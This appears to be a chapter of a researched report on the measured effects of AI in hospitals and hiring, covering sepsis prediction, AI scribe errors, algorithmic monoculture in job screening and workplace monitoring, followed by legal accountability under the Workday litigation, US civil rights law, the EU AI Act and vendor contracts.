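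## Evidence of harm and benefit in hospitals and workplaces

A predictive model can do worse at other hospitals than where it was developed, so researchers use external validation, testing the finished model on patients whose data was not used to build it. Developers usually set aside some of their own records for testing, but these tend to come from the same hospitals, where staff order the same tests and record symptoms in the same way.

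The most common measure of accuracy in these tests is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed the illness a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its widely used sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

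Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by predicting what doctors already suspect, which is of little use to them. Singh thought Epic's definition was the wrong one for patients, though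 he did not think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. AUCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

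#### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each health system can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same hospitals.

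Most alerts were still false. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss many more patients.

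In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis it had been trained to predict. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common step when someone suspects sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore have come from signs that staff were already worried. In the study of four health systems, a similar check lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

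Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives. A randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) in a Cleveland emergency department offers some encouraging evidence for the old one. When doctors and pharmacists could see the alerts, flagged patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. A mediocre model can apparently help if a pharmacist is ready to act on it. But the trial covered only one department and about 600 patients, so the result may not hold in other hospitals.

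In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic's figures, reported by Wong and colleagues. Their patients had no practical way to find out which version was scoring them. The nurses who answered the alerts could see that many were false but usually had no authority to turn the model off.

### What scribes do for physicians

The strongest evidence on ambient scribes comes from two randomised trials published in *NEJM AI* in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with no scribe, while DAX made no clear difference. Physicians with either scribe reported somewhat less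 burnout, though the researchers thought this needed confirmation in larger trials.

The physicians used their scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the results measure the effect of offering physicians a scribe. The effect on a physician who used one all day could be larger.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the second trial, in which 66 physicians and other practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's clinics got Abridge's scribe in three waves. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, and practitioners saved about 20 minutes of note-writing in an eight-hour day. Their professional fulfilment did not improve significantly, Consultant360 reports.

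The savings in ordinary use are similar or smaller. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, cites a study at several sites in which clinicians with AI scribes spent 13 fewer minutes on electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study in which clinicians with scribes did not spend significantly less time on records outside working hours, but each brought in an extra $167 a month by seeing more patients.

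The trials provide much less evidence about patients. The Wisconsin trial listed only one outcome that directly concerned them, which was whether they had a follow-up within two weeks. The researchers also invited 856 patients to be interviewed and spoke to 20, who described their clinicians as more attentive and the notes as easier to read. Those who agreed to an interview may have liked the scribe more than most patients did. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that patients' satisfaction scores did not change after another medical group introduced a scribe. The UCLA researchers called for studies of the quality and cost of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. No trial has yet shown whether scribes lead to more or fewer wrong diagnoses or prescriptions.

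In the Wisconsin trial, 99.92% of patients agreed to be recorded and only 22 refused. The agreement rate was far lower in the New York study by Lawrence and colleagues, where a fuller explanation made patients less willing. The Wisconsin patients may have trusted their clinicians more, heard less about the scribe or found it awkward to refuse.

### Errors in the notes

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, reviewed 356 draft notes of their own patients' visits, written by an AI scribe the physicians had used in summer 2024.

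| Problem in the draft | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something that was said | 9.3% |
| At least one error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it. Another wrongly said the patient had diabetes. Two-thirds of the drafts had no problems.

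The physician is supposed to catch such errors before signing. In a separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, 15% entered the record unedited. If serious errors were equally common in those notes, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would be both unedited and seriously wrong. The true figure may be lower, because physicians normally edit a note when they notice an error, and some notes need no changes. But an edited note can still contain a mistake the physician missed. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot and knew that the hospital was studying errors, so they may have read more carefully than a tired colleague would a year later.

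Newer products also make mistakes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. The same month, Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

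Physicians also make mistakes in their notes, so an error rate for AI scribes means little without a physician error rate for comparison. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by a scribe for the same appointment. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but they scored slightly lower on accuracy. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish how scribes' notes compare with clinicians' in general.

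Most of the benefit measured so far goes to staff and the hospital. Physicians are less exhausted, and Wisconsin's health system cut its spending on remote human scribes by $4.4 million. Patients may benefit too, since an exhausted doctor is more likely to make mistakes, but the trials did not test whether they do. Patients bear most of the risk from a wrong note, because the next doctor may act on it.

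A hospital cannot rely on its first test of a scribe for long. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can change the product without telling anyone, so the scribe in week 15 may not work like the one in week 2. Their team now checks every two weeks for unexpected changes in how clinicians document visits, which a small hospital would struggle to do.

### One hiring system for 156 employers

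Job applicants can rarely compare their results with other people's, and employers see only their own applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by using data from a vendor, pymetrics. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other people in its database. The model recommended applicants whose play resembled the staff's. It did not recommend 42% of applications, and the researchers think employers generally rejected these without a person looking at them.

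#### Why the pooled audit missed the problem

American regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a hiring process may deserve investigation if one racial group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the gap is too large to be chance. Researchers from pymetrics pooled all the applications and found no such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues later pooled the data and got the same result. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

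They then examined each job separately, as American guidelines require of employers. Nearly 11% of the jobs had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these jobs received 26% of the applications from Black people. About 5% had an adverse impact on Asian applicants and received 15% of the applications from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the group with the highest rate for each of these jobs, it would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people.

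An invented example shows how pooling can hide a gap:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Job B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 270 of 500 (54%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.90 |

Job A fails the four-fifths rule badly, but the combined figures pass it. New York City law requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the official guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers. An employer there could therefore buy a product with a clean audit and still use a model that screens out Black applicants for its own vacancy.

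Most applicants did not report their race, so the study probably missed some affected jobs. Adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that its selection method is necessary for the job. The researchers could not check whether people who did well in the games were better at the work.

#### Several applications, one chance

Someone who applies to five employers normally expects five separate decisions. Suppose each employer rejects a share *r* of its applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all *k* employers reject the same person is

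*rᵏ*

If five employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, an applicant has about a 1% chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same model and the same data about the applicant, they will all make the same decision, so the chance rises to 40%. Each employer still rejects 40% of its applicants, so none of them would notice anything unusual. More people are also accepted by all five, but someone looking for work needs only one job, so the extra acceptances are worth less to applicants than the lost chances.

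The pymetrics data fell between these extremes. Of the more than 35,000 people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the same average rejection rate, that figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the software rejected 4%, or about 20 people, from all ten. This second result is less reliable because the group is much smaller.

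In 42 cases the vendor had used one model for more than one employer. More often the models differed but used the same information about the applicant. Pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because she had a cold could therefore be rejected by several employers over most of a year, probably without knowing that her game results were the reason.

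In a simulation, researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, which suggested that nobody was shut out completely, but people do not apply for hundreds of jobs in every industry. When the simulation covered a more realistic range of jobs, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

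People might also be rejected everywhere because they are weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the economists had designed the applications to be similarly appealing and the jobs were all entry-level.

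*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much applicants lose when a shared system screens them out, because passing the first round does little for someone who never gets an interview or a job, and a mixture of systems would also reject people, though different ones. This is a fair objection to counting every lost recommendation as a serious harm, but it is less convincing when the same software keeps rejecting someone for months, since she never gets a chance to persuade a human recruiter. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, alleges that something like this happened to him.

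The study covers one vendor's games, and the data end in 2022. Many employers now use language models to read applications, which could make results more or less alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, predicted that different products would tend to reject the same people if the products shared components, such as training data or an underlying model. Applicants may therefore have fewer separate chances than it seems, even when employers buy from different vendors.

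### Monitoring and pace at work

Electronic monitoring does not seem to improve workers' performance on average, though employers often use it for that purpose. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, with more than 23,000 workers, and found almost no relationship between monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (a correlation of 0.11), regardless of how their employer monitored them. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was open and less invasive.

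Monitoring can work in some workplaces even when it shows no benefit on average. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because waiters put more effort into sales. The software checked till data for a specific kind of misconduct, which is much narrower than recording everything an employee types. Most of this research predates current AI, which can analyse far more of what workers say and do.

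The effects of scheduling depend heavily on the employer's goals for it. Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores in Chicago and San Francisco. Some stores made shifts more consistent from week to week and let workers swap them through an app without asking a manager. Productivity in these stores rose by about 5%. The experiment changed several things at once and did not test AI, but it suggests that an employer can give workers more control over their hours without losing money.

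Some workers prefer to take instructions from software. Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) told some workers in Alibaba's warehouses that an algorithm had assigned their tasks, and told others that a person had. The first group considered the process fairer and worked about 16 to 18% faster. A person who assigns tasks can favour friends, and workers may assume that software does not. The experiments were short and small, and the software was not used to punish slow workers.

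Workers can get hurt when software also enforces a pace. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders published a report on injuries in Amazon's warehouses. They described an internal study in which Amazon employees had linked faster work to more injuries and recommended easing discipline for workers who missed their targets. Amazon did not adopt the recommendation. It said a later review had found the analysis unsound, and accused the committee of relying on outdated and selective information. The staff's report is a political document, but Amazon holds the data that would settle the dispute.

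### Generative AI for workers

The best-known study of generative AI in a workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

Customer service agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Customers were also more polite and less likely to ask for a manager, which benefited the agents as well as the employer.

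The assistant was trained partly on the best agents' past conversations. These agents therefore helped their colleagues catch up but gained little themselves, and their bonuses could fall if the company based pay on how agents compared with one another. They had not individually agreed to this arrangement, although the employer was entitled to use the chats.

We can't tell from these results what happens when workers have to use AI. Some employers now require it. In April 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told staff that using AI was a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. There is little evidence on the effects of such rules. In a 2025 survey for Writer, which sells AI to businesses, 31% of employees said they were undermining their company's AI strategy, for example by refusing to use its tools. Writer has an interest in describing this as a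 problem it can solve, and workers who avoid a bad tool may be helping their employer.

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants assigned to do a task with AI produced better work than those who did it without AI. When they then did a different task alone, they felt less motivated and more bored than people who had worked without AI both times. The study did not include people who chose to use AI, so it cannot show whether they would have felt the same.

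### Comparing chosen and imposed use

Few studies compare people who choose a system with people who have to use it, and most of those cover a single task or employer. Much of the research on AI scribes covers only willing users. The Wisconsin trial admitted only clinicians who were willing to use the technology, the physicians at Davis were volunteers, and those in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* decided at each visit whether to switch the scribe on. A hospital that makes every physician use a scribe should not expect the same drop in exhaustion, because some physicians write quickly and would rather write their own notes.

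Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer than those in the human group, and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI and 22% chose a person. An employer could reasonably conclude that most of its applicants would not mind an AI interview, but the experiment also shows that a large recruiter can offer both kinds.

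Jeffrey Stanton and Janet Barnes-Farrell (1996) studied control over monitoring in a laboratory experiment with 108 people doing office work on a computer. Those who could delay or block the monitoring felt more in control and did better work. The experiment is old and was short, and a worker who blocks monitoring in a real job may worry about what her manager will think.

Giving people a little control over a system may be enough to make them accept it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them a statistical model that predicted better than they did. About a third chose to rely on the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. Those who could adjust the predictions also made better ones, because they relied on the model more.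 A hospital or employer could use this finding to design a better tool, or to get staff to accept a poor one by letting them make changes that hardly matter.

More discretion does not always improve decisions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Applicants had no choice about the test, but managers could overrule its recommendations. Employees hired after the companies adopted the test stayed about 15% longer than earlier hires. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, which suggests that they were relying more on bias or mistaken judgement than on useful private knowledge.

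## Who answers when the system does harm

A person harmed by an AI system may want an apology, money or a corrected record, but first she has to find someone obliged to deal with her complaint. Managers in the OECD survey worried more about unclear accountability for wrong decisions than about any other problem with such software.

In an influential 2007 article, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A court, a school board, an auditor or a manager can be a forum.

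A vendor can be transparent without being accountable. If it publishes its error rates and ignores every letter about them, people know how often the system fails, but nobody has to answer their questions. Liability also differs from accountability, since a company can pay compensation without explaining itself, as often happens in a settlement. Responsibility is a moral idea and does not depend on having to answer to anyone. A teacher who fails an honest student bears some responsibility for the injustice even if nobody asks her about it.

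When an institution buys an AI system, the vendor becomes accountable to that institution, but the people subject to the system may have no forum for questioning the vendor.

### A false accusation

Suppose a 15-year-old at a public high school writes a history essay at home, in her second language. Her teacher runs it through an AI-writing detector that the district bought, and the detector gives a 94% chance that a machine wrote it. The teacher gives her a zero, and she fails the course. The vendor built the detector on another company's language model.

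| | What they can say | Who can make them answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The score was 94%, and the district gave me this tool | The principal, and the parents if the school allows appeals |
| School district | Our policy tells teachers to treat a high score as a reason to look further | The elected school board, and sometimes a court |
| Vendor | Our terms warn users not to rely on the score alone | The district, if its contract gives it that right, and consumer protection agencies |
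| Model supplier | We sell a general model and did not design it to catch cheating | The vendor, if anyone |

When software flags a student's essay, she can put her questions only to the teacher and the district, who know least about why it was flagged. The vendor may know that its detector makes more mistakes with second-language writers, but it does not have to reply to her.

A student's right to be heard depends partly on the punishment. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a student what she is accused of and let her respond, even for a short suspension. Courts are much more reluctant to review grades, so she may have a firmer right to a hearing over a two-day suspension than over a zero that makes her repeat the course.

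So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea in 1996 to computing, where several companies may write parts of one program. She noted that people also tend to accept bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let software companies disclaim liability for products they own.

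Thompson thought some people could still be responsible when many hands contributed to a harm, and he wanted to ask what each person did and knew. The teacher could have talked to the student before grading her. Someone at the district could have asked the vendor how its detector handled second-language writers, a known weakness of detectors since 2023. If the vendor had tested for this and kept a bad result to itself, it would deserve more of the blame than either of them.

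Blame often falls on the person closest to the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Many people blamed the pilots, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

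Teachers, nurses and physicians are in a similar position when a product's terms make them responsible for checking its answers. Turnitin tells schools not to use its AI-writing score as the sole basis for action against a student. This is good advice, and it also gives Turnitin a defense when a teacher ignores it. A physician who signs an AI scribe's note takes responsibility for every sentence, including any she did not check.

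Blaming the nearest human is sometimes fair. If teachers could always blame the software, they would have less reason to look at a student's drafts. Elish's idea is most useful where the person had a duty to check but lacked the time, information or authority to do so properly. A nurse who must answer 30 alerts to find one real case of sepsis will eventually dismiss a correct alert, and disciplining her would not make the alerts more accurate.

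### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on vendors' liability concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment platform. He says they all rejected him. One application, submitted at 12:55 a.m., was rejected within the hour, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, but none of the employers.

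Federal laws against employment discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, because the company does not find candidates for its customers. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

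At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knowingly sold employers a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them what it did. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the vendor were not liable either, it seemed that nobody would be.

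Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue with claims of disparate impact. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

Her reasoning may seem inconsistent with the IXL case, where she found that school districts were not the parents' agents, partly because the parents had no control over them. Employers may seem to lack control over Workday's software too, since they can't see how it ranks people. But *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review essay by Chang, argues that agency law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a recommendation or end the contract, whereas the parents could do nothing like this to their district. Chang would not extend the theory to a vendor that only supplies a database and does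 not score anyone.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard he had to meet as low. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive (2026). On June 22 she rejected most of Workday's challenges to the amended claims. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that she also signalled that California's discrimination law may protect applicants in other states if the conduct took place in California.

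More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the company denies that it did.

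Workday's best argument, which concerns causation, is that employers decide whom to reject and whether to turn on the disputed features. Of the employers described in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had turned on at least one of the features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. If that is right, many of these people may have been rejected or ignored for reasons unrelated to AI.

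The Workday case also shows how little an applicant can find out. To stay in the group, she has to show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, but Workday and its customers have the records that would prove it. If Judge Lin breaks up the group, people could still sue separately, but few would spend years in court over a job they might not have got anyway, and one person's rejections cannot show a statistical pattern.

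### Students' records and regulators' orders

The agent theory depends on the wording of employment law, so it does little for students. A federal law, FERPA, protects their records, but the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue to enforce it. The plaintiff, who had hoped to become a teacher, sued after a university employee told the state's certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury had awarded him more than $1 million, including $450,000 for the breach of FERPA.

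The Supreme Court overturned the FERPA award by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the law limits which schools the Department of Education can fund but does not create rights that individuals can enforce in court. Cutting off a school's federal money would hurt all its students, and the department appears never to have done it. The department can also bar a school, for at least five years, from sharing records with a vendor that has misused them. Families who want compensation have to rely on other laws, as in the PowerSchool cases.

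Regulators can act against a vendor without waiting for someone to sue, as the FTC did with Edmodo. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of overstating what they could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Two months earlier the Texas attorney general had settled with Pieces Technologies, which supplied hospitals with AI summaries of patients' records. Pieces had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain such figures and to tell customers about known risks.

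Both settlements helped the buyers, but the students who walked through the scanners and the patients whose records the software summarised got neither money nor an explanation. Regulators also take few cases, and they tend to choose ones where a company made a false claim or mishandled data. They have weaker grounds to act against a vendor that admits its detector is often wrong.

### Proving discrimination by statistics

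Biased software seldom leaves evidence that anyone meant to discriminate, so the people it harms usually need statistics to prove discrimination. The US government has largely stopped using such proof. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April an executive order told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which rely on statistical proof, and in December the Justice Department deleted its disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. Chang points out that none of this changed the employment statutes, so Mobley and other applicants can still sue.

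Students have lost more legal protection. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue schools under the federal rules on disparate impact, which cover policies that disproportionately harm a racial group even without intent, so they relied on the government to enforce those rules. The Department of Education has now withdrawn its rule. Shauna Knox writes in The Hechinger Report that the department's civil rights office will act only on proof that a school or district intended to discriminate. If a detector wrongly flagged twice as many Black students as white students, the Black students' families would have few ways to challenge it under federal law.

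Supporters of the change argue that unequal results often have causes outside the institution, and that fear of an investigation can lead it to adjust decisions by race. The worry is reasonable, but under the old rules unequal results alone did not prove a violation, because the institution could still justify the practice, for instance by showing that it was necessary for an educational goal. A district that had never checked its detector would have had to check it before offering such a defence.

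### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the school, hospital or employer. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, test the product and write instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. An employer must also tell workers before it uses such a system on them.

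Article 27 also requires an impact assessment from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services. Before first using a system, a public school would have to describe whom it affects, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then notify the national regulator of the results. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this, even if it uses AI to reject thousands of applicants.

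Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from an institution that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask about the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The vendor has no duty to answer her, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. The right applies even when a human made the final decision, so it covers more cases than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

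This gives a person one clear place to ask, but both articles leave gaps. The Act lists AI that detects prohibited behaviour "during tests" as high-risk, a category that may not include a detector for essays written at home. Neither article covers AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, though both cover systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. People can complain to a regulator, but the Act does not entitle them to compensation.

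In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A school could therefore use an older detector for years before these duties apply to it.

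The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the EU did not postpone have applied since August 2, 2026, so Article 86 may already apply. But an institution needs information from the vendor to explain a decision, and the vendor's duty to supply it starts later, so few people are likely to get a useful explanation before the end of 2027.

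New EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product, may make it easier to get compensation for some kinds of harm. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt them. The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data, and they let judges order companies to disclose evidence. They would help a patient injured by a faulty system, but not someone who lost only a job or a grade.

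### What a contract can do

A contract can require a vendor to answer questions that the law does not, but many standard terms limit the vendor's responsibility instead. A vendor may supply the product "as is", without promising that it works for the buyer's purpose. It may also cap its liability, often at what the customer paid over the past year. In the invented example of a district that pays $60,000 a year for an AI maths tutor for 4,000 students, the cap would be $60,000, or $15 per student. If a leak of students' answers cost more than that, the district or the families would bear the rest.

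Under an indemnity, one party agrees to cover another's legal costs and damages. A district might get the vendor to pay if a family sues over the tutor, but some standard terms make the customer indemnify the vendor. Who indemnifies whom matters more to a small district than most of the features it compares. Fellows advises employers to review the indemnities and audit rights in their contracts, along with any vendor statements about bias testing.

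Even a contract that is good for the buyer may not help anyone else, because usually only the parties can enforce it. The judge in the Chicago PowerSchool case let a student argue that the contract was meant to benefit him directly, but many contracts state that they give no rights to third parties. A district could negotiate to remove that sentence and let families enforce the clauses on data, though the vendor might charge more to cover the risk.

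### The teachers' union standard

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, has tried to improve these contracts for all districts at once. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets out an agreement that the union reached with Microsoft in September 2026. The academy is a training centre that the union launched in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies the union hopes to hold to the standard also help fund the academy.

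| Principle | Main commitment by the vendor |
|---|---|
| 1. Training | Not to train AI on data from students or staff, except for narrow safety purposes |
| 2. Data collection | To collect only what the product needs |
| 3. Ownership | To let the district export and delete its data |
| 4. Human oversight | To allow human review of AI decisions, and let districts turn products off |
| 5. Accountability | To keep outside certifications and report data breaches within 72 hours |
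| 6. Security | To limit access to data and have outsiders test its defences every year |
| 7. Families | To publish plain-language guides to its products |
| 8. Equity | To test products on diverse groups of students and pay for an independent study |
| 9. New features and exit | To let districts control major new features, and put up no barriers to leaving |
| 10. After the contract | Never to sell the data or train on them |

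Once a district adds these terms to its contract with Microsoft, it can end the contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and it can seek damages. But the standard refers to damages available under the district's agreement or the law, so a liability cap in the existing contract may still apply.

The 72-hour notice covers unauthorised access to data and goes to the district, which has to decide what to tell families. A chatbot that gave a student dangerous advice would not trigger the notice.

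Families cannot enforce the promise of plain-language guides, and only the academy and the union can enforce the promise of an independent study. Microsoft agrees to defend the academy and the AFT if a district or user sues them over a Microsoft education product. The standard includes no such promise to districts or individual teachers.

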